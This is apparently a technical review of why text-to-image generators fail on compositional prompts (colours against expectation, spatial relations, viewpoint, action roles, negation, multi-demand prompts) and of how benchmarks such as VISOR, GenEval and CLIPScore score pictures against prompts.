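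### When the request contradicts experience

Unlike books and vases, which come in any colour, stop signs are red. When a prompt specified a "white stop sign", FLUX.1-dev drew a red one, and it drew an ordinary orange for "red orange", according to *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026). The model could have learned the stop sign's colour from training pictures rather than taken it from another word in the prompt.

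A simple calculation shows how strong this influence can be. For a caption c that mentions a stop sign and the word "white", and with guidance off, a model that has learned its training data perfectly would draw white and red signs in the ratio

P(white | c) / P(red | c) = [P(white) / P(red)] × [P(c | white) / P(c | red)],

where "white" and "red" mean the colour of the sign. Suppose one stop sign in 1,000 is white and the rest are red. Captions for red stop signs also mention white sometimes, because of snow, a van or the lettering. If 2% of them do, and every caption for a white sign does, the last ratio is 50. The model would then draw a white sign only about one time in 20. For a book, white and red are about equally common to begin with, so the same caption evidence would give a white book 98% of the time.

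These numbers are invented, but they show how a model can miss the request even if it learned nothing incorrect. In a caption, "white" may describe anything in the picture, whereas someone who types "a white stop sign" means the sign. Guidance makes a white sign more likely, but it strengthens the influence of "stop sign" as well as "white".

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) gives some experimental support. It studied diffusion models that choose between captions by testing how well each caption helps them reconstruct a picture. These models paired properties with the wrong objects less often than an OpenCLIP model did. The paper traced part of their remaining error to learned combinations of colour and object, and that part of the error reversed when the test broke the usual associations.

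Expectations can also change what a word refers to. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", Kaplan and colleagues got a zebra crossing instead of the animal. When they used only the embedding of "pool" from the prompt "a pool by a table", they got a pool table. The mistake was therefore already in the encoding, so correcting the attention maps would not fix it.

Image generators don't always follow learned expectations when a prompt contradicts them. The newer models got 93 to 97% of the colour prompts used by Hayes and colleagues right, a set that includes a red sheep driving a white car. The stop sign and the orange come from a paper presenting a competing model, which drew both correctly. Those examples were chosen to show that model's advantage, so they don't provide a failure rate. "Red orange" is also the name of a colour. Expectations about how objects relate may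 be harder to override. On prompts that reverse a normal relation, the same newer models succeeded at most 7% of the time.

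## Spatial relations, roles and negation

A colour belongs to one object, but a relation such as "on" or "left of" belongs to a pair. In the prompt "a blue cube on a red sphere", only "on" compares the two objects. Vatsa and colleagues express it as a pair of geometric conditions. Suppose the cube c and the sphere s each fill a rectangle with its top left corner at (x, y), width w and height h, with y increasing down the picture. Then "c is on s" requires

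|y_c + h_c − y_s| < ε and [x_c, x_c + w_c] ∩ [x_s, x_s + w_s] ≠ ∅.

The first part requires the bottom of the cube to be within a small distance ε of the top of the sphere, and the second requires the two to overlap horizontally. Both conditions depend on where the sphere is, so neither can be checked from the cube's part of the picture alone. They are harder to meet because the first denoising steps fix most of the layout, so the relation has to take effect while both objects are still mostly noise.

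Captions often omit positions, as they do numbers. For *Getting it Right* (2024), Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues searched several collections of captioned pictures for spatial words. "Left" appeared in 0.16% of the captions in COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and in 0.27% of those from LAION. "Below" was even rarer. A caption that mentions a side may leave unclear whose viewpoint applies. If a man faces the camera with a dog on his left, the dog is on the right of the picture.

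### Two objects, from 2022 to 2026

Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, wrote 25,280 prompts such as "a microwave to the left of a sink", covering every pair of 80 common objects. They made four pictures per prompt and used an object detector to compare the objects' positions. Their score, VISOR, is the share of pictures that contain both objects in the requested arrangement.

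The best model, DALL-E 2, scored 38%, and the original Stable Diffusion scored 19%. Missing objects caused much of the failure, since only 64% of DALL-E 2's pictures contained both objects. Of those, 59% had the right relation, compared with about 50% for random placement. DALL-E 2 got all four pictures right for 7.5% of the prompts. Its pictures for equivalent prompts, such as "a cat above a dog" and "a dog below a cat", had the same arrangement only 48% of the time, so the relation had little influence on the layout. The detector's results matched human judgments for 77 to 89% of pictures, depending on the model, so the scores are approximate.

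Chatterjee and colleagues then tested whether better captions would help. They instructed a vision-language model to write new captions for about 6 million pictures, describing positions and relative sizes, and called the result SPRIGHT. The word "left" now appeared in 18 to 27% of captions. They further trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small samples, using ordinary captions half the time and spatial ones the other half. The table shows percentages on the VISOR prompts.

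| Training | Both objects present | Relation right when both are present | Both present and relation right | All four pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 47.8 | 63.2 | 30.3 | 4.7 |
| About 13,500 pictures | 53.6 | 67.2 | 36.0 | 9.1 |
| 444 pictures with more than 18 objects each | 60.7 | 71.2 | 43.2 | 16.2 |

The third column of figures is the product of the first two, so the gain can be split between them. In proportional terms, about two-thirds of the improvement from 30.3 to 43.2 came from drawing both objects more often, and one-third from placing them correctly more often. Better spatial captions helped, but much of the benefit wasn't specifically spatial.

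The new captions also contained many mistakes. People checked sentences from 3,000 of them and judged only two-thirds correct. *CoMPaSS* (2024) instead selects training pairs in which the relation is unambiguous because the two objects are distinct, are similar in size and barely overlap. Although the models trained only on pairs of objects, they also improved on prompts with three.

Today's best models usually get simple directions right. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* On the simplest prompts, which gave directions from the viewer's position, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 placed the object correctly 94% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 88%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 41%, partly because missing objects counted as failures.

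### Whose left?

Gu and colleagues were mainly interested in directions that depend on which way an object faces. If a teddy bear faces the viewer, a ball on the bear's own left should appear to the right of the bear in the picture. They wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts, each pair describing one layout once from the viewer's position and once from an object's.

When the object's left was also the viewer's left, the models were right 61% of the time with the object's viewpoint and 66% with the viewer's. When the two were opposite, accuracy was 19% with the object's viewpoint and 69% with the viewer's. Both wordings described the same layouts, so the models could often draw the arrangement but failed to work it out from the object's viewpoint. In 74% of these reversed cases where the evaluator could locate all the objects, the model put the object on the side of the picture that the word named.

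*FoR-SALE* (2025) reports a similar gap for GPT-4o's image generator, which got 95% of relations right when they were described from the viewer's position but only 24% when they were described from an object's position.

Having a language model spell out the conversion helped only slightly. On 120 prompts, Gu and colleagues found that rewriting raised the average accuracy of three models from 25% to 28%, on a measure that also required each object to face the right way. Accuracy was 29% when they kept a rewritten prompt's picture only if a vision-language model judged it an improvement, but that further gain is too small to mean much on a sample of this size.

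### How a generator places two objects

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) looked for the parts of a network that turn a word like "above" into a position. They trained diffusion transformers, the type of network behind many current image generators, from scratch on pictures of two coloured shapes, with prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour went with which shape, and the spatial relation last.

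In one version, each word's embedding was a fixed random vector combined with a code for its place in the sentence. The generator therefore got no help from a trained text encoder. Wang and colleagues traced the relation to two attention heads, each one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer:

1. The relation head connects the relation word to places on the canvas. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top and fades towards the bottom. It marks the patches where the first object in the prompt should go, and it is active from the very first step, before there is any picture.
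2. The object head becomes active a few steps later. It uses those marks to connect the right patches to the word "square", and the square forms there.

Removing the relation head's attention to the relation words cut the share of correct relations from 67% to 33%, while removing the same attention from other heads made almost no difference.

A second version used the T5 encoder and worked differently. T5 mixes information between words, so the embedding of "circle" also carries information about the relation. Hiding the relation words from the generator had little effect, but hiding the second shape word cut accuracy by 50%. Wang and colleagues could move an object by changing that embedding alone, subtracting a vector for "lower left" and adding one for "lower right".

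This arrangement was fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the T5 version's accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, although the colours and shapes stayed correct. The accuracy of the version with random vectors rose from 84% to 86%. The extra word slightly changes the embedding of "circle", and the generator treats part of that change as a different position.

These are toy models. Ordinary captions often contain "the", so a generator trained on them is unlikely to fail because of it, though other changes of wording might have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, an existing image generator, and found relation information in both the relation word and the object words. This is weak support, because PixArt-Sigma drew relations with any real success for only 8 of the 30 object pairs they tried.

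### A mouse chasing a cat

An action gives each participant a role. To show a mouse chasing a cat, a picture needs the mouse behind the cat, both facing the right way, and poses that make clear who is fleeing. *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) found that image generators tend to draw the cat chasing the mouse instead.

Their test, RoleBench, covers ten actions, such as chasing, riding, feeding and carrying, each with a common direction and its rare reverse. A judge model scores each picture against the prompt and against the reversed prompt. The bias is

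β = score for the reversed prompt − score for the actual prompt,

so a positive β means that the picture fits the opposite of the request better. All five models they tested had a positive β for rare directions, from 10 points for AuraFlow2 to 23 for SDXL. DALL-E 3's pictures scored 69 for the actual prompt and 85 for its reverse. For common directions, β was strongly negative. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

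Rarity alone doesn't explain the bias. Malakouti and Kovashka report that models succeed with "mouse chasing boy", which must also be rare in training data. They argue that the difference is how common the reverse is, since pictures of cats chasing mice are much more common than pictures of boys chasing mice. As with the white stop sign, weak evidence from the prompt may be enough when both directions are rare, but not when the reverse is far more common.

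They used this idea in a training method called ReBind. For "mouse chasing cat" it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o suggests intermediate scenes. Active ones keep the mouse as the chaser ("mouse chasing boy"), and passive ones keep the cat as the one being chased ("girl chasing cat"). "Mouse chasing dog" would be a bad choice because its reverse is also common.
2. DALL-E 3 draws these scenes, and a filter keeps the pictures with a negative β.
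3. Further training on these pictures adjusts a small set of add-on weights in SDXL to reduce λ·L_active + L_passive, where each L is the usual denoising penalty. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and rises during training, because the active role is often harder to learn.

Adding training pictures of the intermediate scenes, but none of mice chasing cats, reduced SDXL's bias from 23.1 to 7.9. Training directly on DALL-E 3's pictures for the common and rare prompts left the bias at 14.7, probably because DALL-E 3 tended to draw the common direction for both kinds of prompt.

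But most of the improvement came from pictures fitting the reversed prompt less well. The score for the reversed prompt fell from 79.7 to 65.8, while the score for the actual prompt barely rose, from 56.6 to 57.9. On average, the pictures still fitted the reversed prompt better.

The paper's headline result is that people preferred ReBind's pictures 78% of the time over those from RRNet, an earlier method built on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The figure was 73% against DALL-E 3 and 69% against plain SDXL, which is the fairest comparison. The study used ReBind's three highest-scoring pictures, and a preferred picture may still be incorrect. GPT-4o also chose the intermediate scenes to suit the particular actions in the test, so the result doesn't show that SDXL learned to handle roles in general.

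### A cup that isn't red

Someone who photographs a bowl of fruit without bananas will probably caption it "a bowl of fruit", so the word "bananas" in training data nearly always comes with a picture of bananas. Vatsa and colleagues say that negation is rare in web captions and describe several typical errors with words such as "no", "not" and "without". A model may draw the excluded object anyway, apply the negation to the wrong phrase, or leave out more than the prompt asked.

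*NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured a related ability with 4,800 prompts. The prompts negate properties and relations, as in "a non-red cup" or "the backpack is not above the parking meter", rather than asking models to leave out objects with "no" or "without". The cup still has to appear, so a model can't pass by drawing an empty table. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures from six of the eleven models tested, for prompts with one positive or one negated statement.

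| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3 | 42.6 |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8 | 29.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2 | 48.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 |

Nine of the eleven models did worse with the negated statement. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but this doesn't mean they understand negation. A cup of any other colour satisfies "non-red", so a model that often ignores colour words will pass by accident.

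Colours showed the largest drop, from 85% correct to 31%. A model that ignored the colour word and picked at random from the benchmark's ten colours would do much better, drawing a red cup only one time in ten when asked for a non-red one. The likely explanation is that "red" makes the cup red and "non-" does little to prevent it. However, Elfatairy and colleagues didn't test neutral prompts such as "a cup", so some of the objects may have had the forbidden colour by default. Across all the prompts, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out in 41.5% of the failed statements.

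Negation lowered accuracy less for relations, by about 15 points for directions such as "above" and hardly at all for "near" and "far". Negated statements about depth even scored slightly higher than positive ones, but in over half of the negated cases that passed, the detector could not determine which object was in front.

All eleven models are open, so the results don't show how commercial systems perform. A system that first rewrites "a non-red cup" as "a blue cup" could avoid the problem.

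Attempts to fix negation inside the model have helped little so far. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder with one trained on negation raised the model's overall score from 14.5% to 14.9%. Chatterjee and colleagues changed some of their training captions from "to the right of" to "not to the left of", which raised a spatial score on negated prompts from 0.066 to 0.069.

Many image generators offer a workaround called a negative prompt, a separate field where the user lists unwanted things. In guidance, the noise estimate made with this list replaces the one made with no prompt, so a guidance weight above 1 pushes the picture away from the listed things. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that the model doesn't have to interpret a negation for this to work. Vatsa and colleagues caution that the listed things may still appear.

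### What the words alone can't settle

Relations, roles and negation all require a model to use the structure of a sentence as well as its words. Wang and colleagues trained one model on random vectors that represented the words in a prompt but not their order, so "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" gave it the same input. It drew the right shapes and colours in 86 to 90% of pictures, but put the colours on the right shapes in only 42%. It also got the relation right in half of those, or 21% of all pictures.

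A model that ignores structure gets left and right correct in about half its pictures, and the 2022 models did not do much better when they drew both objects. It would do worse on roles, because it would draw whichever direction is more common. It would usually draw a red cup when asked for "a non-red cup".

The best current models get plain left and right correct about nine times in ten, so they do use word order. But they can do this by giving "left" a fixed meaning, the same side of the canvas every time. A fixed meaning fails when "left" depends on which way a bear is facing, or when a prefix reverses the meaning of "red". On those prompts, even recent models often use the word's usual meaning and ignore its context.

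## What happens when one prompt makes many demands

A prompt for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows makes seven demands. A model can meet each one fairly often and still rarely meet all seven in the same picture. Its atom-level accuracy, the share of individual demands its pictures meet, can therefore be much higher than its prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts for which the picture meets every demand.

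### The product rule

Suppose a model meets each atom with probability p, independently of the others. Each atom then multiplies the chance of success by p, so the model meets all n atoms in a prompt with probability pⁿ. The table shows this as a percentage.

| Atom-level accuracy | 3 atoms | 7 atoms | 10 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51 | 21 | 11 |
| 90% | 73 | 48 | 35 |
| 95% | 86 | 70 | 60 |
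| 99% | 97 | 93 | 90 |

A steep fall in success on longer prompts therefore doesn't show that a model has special trouble with combinations. The rule also makes steady progress look sudden. When accuracy on each atom rises from 80% to 90%, success on ten-atom prompts more than triples.

### How well the rule fits

Kamath and colleagues' benchmark has 100 prompts at each length from three to ten atoms. For half of the prompts, annotators checked every atom separately, which gives both atom-level and whole-prompt accuracy for the same pictures. The predictions below are new calculations from the published averages. Each is the average of a model's atom-level accuracy raised to each power from three to ten. All figures are percentages, for prompts that no language model had rewritten.

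| Model | Atom-level accuracy | Predicted prompt-level accuracy | Observed prompt-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 35.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 10.9 | 15.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 64.5 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| SDXL | 45.3 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

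The rule's prediction is within five points of the actual score for every model, so most of the gap between 84% of atoms correct and 31% of prompts correct comes from errors on individual atoms adding up. The remaining differences are close to what chance could produce, since about 400 pictures per model leave a margin of error of four or five points for the best models. But they follow a pattern, with the two strongest models scoring below the prediction and the other six above it.

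Some kinds of atom are harder than others, which helps explain the shortfall. This table shows the percentage of each kind that four of the models got right.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
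| FLUX.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |

For a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal. The bicycle prompt has two objects, two attributes, two counts and a position. With Gemini's rates, the chance of getting all of them right is

0.990² × 0.914² × 0.701² × 0.702 ≈ 28%.

Those seven rates average 84.5%. If each atom independently had that rate, all seven would be correct 31% of the time. Unequal difficulty therefore accounts for two or three percentage points, roughly half of Gemini's shortfall.

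Failures that cluster have the opposite effect, because the same number of failed atoms spoils fewer pictures when the failures occur together. If a model meets 90% of the atoms on half of its prompts and 50% on the other half, its average is 70%, so the product rule predicts that it will succeed on 8% of seven-atom prompts. It actually succeeds on 24%, nearly all of them from the easy half.

Missing objects cause this sort of clustering. If the cows don't appear, the picture also fails on "three", "plastic" and "in front of". FLUX.1-dev gets about one object in nine wrong, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 nearly half. Gemini and Qwen-Image get about 1% wrong, so missing objects cause little clustering to offset the loss from unequal difficulty. That would explain why only the weaker models exceed the prediction.

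### Short prompts and long ones

The averages hide a larger discrepancy. The next table divides the same pictures by prompt length, again in percentages.

| Model | 3–6 atoms, predicted | 3–6 atoms, observed | 7–10 atoms, predicted | 7–10 atoms, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 47.5 | 48.5 | 24.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 42.0 | 44.5 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Bagel | 24.0 | 28.0 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
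| FLUX.1-dev | 18.2 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

All four models do at least as well as predicted on the shorter prompts and worse than predicted on the longer ones. For the two strongest models, the long-prompt results are about half the prediction, and with about 200 pictures in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Clustered failures can't explain it either, because clustering should raise the results most on long prompts.

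The same kinds of atom seem to become harder to satisfy in longer prompts. One ten-atom prompt, for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants", has three objects, three attributes, two counts, a position and an action. Gemini's success rates for those kinds of atom give a 22% chance of success, but Gemini succeeded on only 4% of ten-atom prompts. A harder mix of atoms in long prompts could explain that gap only if this prompt's mix is unusually easy.

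Crowding is a likely reason. The flamingo prompt calls for thirteen separate things in one frame, while "two metal toys" calls for two. Generators have trouble keeping many objects separate, and the croissants leave less room for the flamingos.

### Accumulation or interference?

Vatsa and colleagues make a stronger claim: models that are accurate on single kinds of demand show "severe interference" when a prompt combines them. They define an interference ratio for a prompt y,

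ρ(y) = F(y) / [F_count(y) × F_spatial(y) × F_negation(y)],

where F(y) is the chance that a picture meets every demand and the other terms are the chances of meeting each kind. When ρ is 1, the product rule holds. When it is below 1, the combination does worse than the separate rates predict.

Their hypothetical example has three kinds of demand, each with a 70% success rate. The product rule gives 34.3%, and with ρ at about 0.58 the result falls to 20%. Vatsa and colleagues cite the 2023 benchmark T2I-CompBench for the general pattern. Across all prompt lengths, the figures above give a ratio of just under 0.9 for Gemini and Qwen-Image, and 1.4 for FLUX.1-dev. On prompts with seven or more atoms, however, Gemini's ratio is 0.56.

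The formula's result depends on whether the separate success rates come from separate prompts or from the combined prompt. Suppose a model draws four bicycles correctly 90% of the time when asked for nothing else, and does equally well with three cows. When one prompt asks for both, each count is right only 70% of the time, and both are right 49% of the time. The rates from the combined prompt predict exactly that, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the ratio is 1. The rates from the separate prompts predict 81%, so the ratio is about 0.6. Interference can therefore occur in two ways. Extra demands can make every demand harder to meet, as in this example, or meeting one demand can make a failure on another more likely within the same picture.

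The success rates in *GenEval 2* come from combined prompts, so they already include some interference between demands. A good fit to the product rule therefore can't rule out interference. To separate interference from accumulation, a researcher has to test the same demand alone and alongside other demands, keeping its difficulty the same.

*ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test. It started with one object and added one to seven concepts from eight categories, such as colour, number, texture, style and spatial relation. GPT-4o turned each set of concepts into a prompt, producing 300 prompts at each level, and later checked the pictures. DALL-E 3, the best of the eight models, got everything right in 83% of pictures with one added concept and 8% with seven. The oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, was already near zero with three added concepts.

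If the basic object always appears and each added concept succeeds 83% of the time, seven added concepts should succeed together 27% of the time. The observed rate of 8% suggests strong interference between concepts, but part of the gap may arise because longer prompts probably had a larger share of hard concepts. With one added concept, DALL-E 3 scored 100% on colours and styles, 75% on numbers and 61% on spatial relations, and the sampling rules allowed only one style per prompt but put no such limit on spatial relations. The scoring may also exaggerate the fall. At seven added concepts, people gave the pictures much higher marks than GPT-4o did, although Wu and colleagues suspect that the people overlooked details.

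Computational hardness is a poor explanation for failures at ten atoms, though Vatsa and colleagues also offer it as a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Deciding whether a set of spatial relations can all hold at once is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But this result concerns how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the number of objects. A prompt with three kinds of object and two relations allows few arrangements, and a person can sketch a valid one in seconds.

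Their argument from training data is more plausible. They report that negation appears in roughly 0.4 to 2.5% of captions in several large collections, that fewer than 2% of samples show more than five objects, and that fewer than 5% have complex spatial arrangements. If these features occurred independently at 1, 2 and 5%, only one sample in 100,000 would have all three. Wu and colleagues found a similar scarcity in 882 captions from LAION, where the average caption covered 2.75 of their eight categories and none covered more than six.

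No training set could cover every combination, so a model has to recombine what it learned from other pictures. Even the vocabulary of *GenEval 2*, with 40 objects, 18 attributes, six counts and six positions, allows more than 100 million prompts with the same pattern as the bicycle prompt.

### Training on controlled scenes

Jeong and colleagues tested recombination directly by controlling everything a model saw in training. They used 3D software to render simple scenes and called the collection MOSAIC. It has three basic tasks:

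- Attribution: a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours.
- Spatial relations: a sphere at one of ten angles around a brown sphere.
- Counting: one to ten identical spheres.

Researchers trained small diffusion models from scratch on 2,000 to 100,000 pictures. The models received each request as a numerical code instead of a sentence, so a misreading of language can't explain the failures. The researchers then checked the results with image classifiers that were almost perfect on such scenes.

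The models were more than 90% accurate on colours and positions with every amount of training data. Their counting was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures because they had memorised them. Counting accuracy fell sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn the general pattern from, and it recovered at 100,000. Making some numbers rarer than others in the training data had much less effect than the total amount of data.

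At its best point, one model trained on 10,000 pictures drew a single sphere correctly every time and ten spheres correctly 44% of the time. With further training, its pictures stayed sharp and the training penalty kept falling, but it increasingly drew too few spheres. This shows directly that the usual penalty can improve while counting gets worse. Counting accuracy also fell when Jeong and colleagues further trained Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,500 pictures that were more realistic, even though spatial accuracy rose.

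The experiments also varied how crowded the scenes were, which can show interference. The attribution scenes had duplicate spheres and cubes, up to ten objects in total, and the spatial-relation scenes had extra blue spheres that had no part in the request. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell on both tasks, though less than it did for counting. The demand itself had hardly changed, so the extra objects must have made it harder to meet. Confining each sphere to its own sector of the scene made counting much more accurate.

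In another experiment, Jeong and colleagues removed whole combinations from the training data. Ten colours and ten counts make 100 pairs, which fit in a square table. Each diagonal of the table contains every colour once and every count once. Removing a diagonal therefore takes out ten pairs, such as "three red spheres", but leaves red spheres in other numbers and groups of three in other colours. They removed up to eight of the ten diagonals and kept the total number of pictures about the same. They did the same for pairs of colours and for pairs of a colour and an angle.

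Accuracy on the hidden pairs fell as the researchers removed more diagonals. It fell least for attribution, more for counting and most sharply for spatial relations, even though the models still accurately drew the spatial pairs they had seen. With half the pairs hidden, a wrong colour was usually a similar one, such as red or blue for purple, and a wrong count was usually off by one. Wrong positions were scattered around the circle with no clear pattern, so the models seem not to have learned angle separately from the colour paired with it.

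A grid layout improved positions and counts somewhat, but it made colours less accurate once about half the pairs were hidden, and the share of pictures that met both demands barely changed. Vatsa and colleagues call this kind of trade-off between demands "constraint trading".

MOSAIC shows that knowing each part separately isn't enough, and that spatial relations depend most on whether the particular combination appeared in training. Jeong and colleagues go further, concluding that the failure on unseen combinations reflects a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that broad, because the models had about 90 million parameters, generated 128-by-128-pixel images and trained on at most 100,000 examples, and more data did improve accuracy on hidden pairs. Large models clearly recombine to some extent, since Gemini got 58% of the three- and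 four-atom prompts right in a test that pairs its words mostly at random.

### Very hard prompts in late 2026

Hu and colleagues made their 801 prompts difficult by giving each one at least one very hard demand, such as drawing 35 objects, rather than many ordinary ones. Each picture must first pass some easy questions, such as whether it shows dice at all, and scores zero if it fails any of them. The hard questions come next, an average of 2.2 per picture. The strict score gives credit only if the picture passes all the hard questions, while the relaxed score gives partial credit for each one it passes.

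The table shows strict scores followed by relaxed scores, out of 100.

| Model | All prompts | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 / 40.0 | 17.1 / 27.0 | 11.2 / 30.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 / 28.4 | 10.4 / 20.7 | 9.9 / 23.7 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 / 29.6 | 13.2 / 25.0 | 18.4 / 34.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 / 25.4 | 6.8 / 18.3 | 8.1 / 20.9 |
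| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 / 23.4 | 5.2 / 17.3 | 10.1 / 24.9 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 / 15.3 | 1.3 / 6.0 | 5.5 / 12.0 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 / 10.3 | 1.4 / 7.5 | 5.6 / 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 / 5.7 | 3.1 / 7.1 | 1.6 / 7.4 |

Because the prompts are deliberately hard, these scores don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The two specialised columns also cover more than counts and directions. The quantity prompts include exact angles and instrument readings, and the spatial prompts include three-point perspective and solids unfolded flat. A model may fail all of these even if it reliably puts a ball to the left of a box.

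The benchmark is more useful for measuring progress. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also called Nano Banana, met 84% of the atoms in *GenEval 2*, but its strict score was 5.5 overall and 1.3 on quantity. Its successor, Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 overall and 17.1 on quantity. OpenAI's strict score rose from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. Open models have improved less. FLUX.2 dev has the same strict score as FLUX.1 dev, 3.5, although its relaxed score is higher.

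The choice between strict and relaxed scoring can change which of two models ranks higher. Seedream 5.0 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-Image-2.5 on the strict score and slightly behind on the relaxed one. On the spatial prompts, Nano Banana Pro's relaxed score is nearly three times its strict score, so many of its pictures meet part of a hard request. Small differences between models mean little, partly because the test drops a picture when the judge model can't locate the relevant objects. That happens more often with weaker models, so the models aren't all scored on exactly the same prompts.

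### Demands the prompt only implies

Some prompts don't state everything the picture should show. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ripe tomato squeezed tightly in a fist. The prompt never mentions juice, but a correct picture should show it bursting out. The paper distinguishes composition, the ability to draw what a prompt states, from reasoning, the ability to infer the rest.

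The benchmark T2I-CoReBench has 1,080 prompts and about 13,500 yes-or-no questions. Four of its twelve categories test composition with very dense scenes. A typical prompt in one of these categories specifies about 25 objects, about 20 attributes of one subject, or about 15 relations or pieces of text. The other eight categories test reasoning. For example, the model may have to show the result of a procedure or the starting state that would explain some clues. These prompts usually involve five to ten elements that the model has to infer.

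Across 38 models, Li and colleagues found that composition was improving steadily but remained inadequate in dense scenes. Reasoning was further behind, and they call it the main bottleneck. Their score is the share of elements that are correct in a picture, so it resembles atom-level accuracy and makes dense prompts look easier than they are. If errors were independent, a model that draws each of 25 objects correctly 95% of the time would get the whole scene right only 28% of the time.

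GenOlympiad suggests that the order has since changed for at least one model. Its prompts on latent computation, such as the one with 23 dice, require the system to work out something that the prompt doesn't state. Nano Banana Pro gets a strict score of 38.1 on these, more than twice its score on quantity and more than three times its score on spatial reasoning. GPT-Image-2.5 gets only 6.5, but its score rises steeply when a language model works on the prompt first. The categories differ in difficulty, so the scores can't be used to rank the underlying abilities. But the results show that a system can become fairly good at working out what a picture should contain and still often fail to draw the right number of things in the right places.

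## How pictures are scored against prompts

People can check pictures against prompts fairly reliably, but checking thousands of pictures from every new model this way is slow and expensive, so developers rely mostly on automatic scorers. FLUX.1-dev's attempt at "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", which Kamath and colleagues used to illustrate their own scorer, can show how the main ones work. According to their judge model, the picture shows white bicycles in front of plastic cows but has the wrong number of both. It therefore meets five of the prompt's seven atoms, or individual requirements, and fails the prompt.

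### CLIPScore: one number for similarity

CLIPScore dates from 2021. CLIP turns the picture into a vector v and the prompt into a vector t, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

v·t / (‖v‖ ‖t‖).

CLIP scoring is fast and works for any prompt. The bicycle picture will probably score well, because it contains bicycles, cows, something white and something plastic. A fifth bicycle hardly changes what the picture is about, so it should have little effect on the vector. CLIP also has trouble telling a caption from the same caption with its properties swapped, so a picture of plastic bicycles and white cows might score about as well. The score doesn't show which requirement the picture failed, and someone has to choose a cutoff to turn it into a pass or fail.

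### GenEval: finding and measuring the objects

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) scores pictures against prompts using an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object it recognises and names the object. Its 553 prompts cover six tasks.

| Task | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a backpack |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a baseball bat and a fork |
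| Counting | 80 | a photo of three apples |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a blue carrot |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a toothbrush below a pizza |
| Colour binding | 100 | a photo of a green tennis racket and a black dog |

The scorer checks a picture as follows:

1. The detector looks for 80 kinds of everyday object and keeps every detection with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts the threshold is 0.9, because at 0.3 the detector reported too many objects.
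2. For a count, the number of boxes must equal the number in the prompt.
3. For a colour, the program cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and has CLIP choose between "a photo of a blue carrot", "a photo of a red carrot" and so on.
4. For a position, the program compares the centres of the boxes. Object A is left of object B if x_B − x_A > m, where the margin m depends on the size of the boxes.
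5. The picture scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise.

A model's GenEval score is its average within each task, averaged again over the six tasks.

The detector can recognise both bicycles and cows, so GenEval could reject the bicycle picture for its counts, but it has no check for "plastic" or "in front of". Bicycles are also hard for it to score. Ghosh and colleagues found that gaps in an object can leave background in the cut-out and mislead the colour check, and that overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into a single box.

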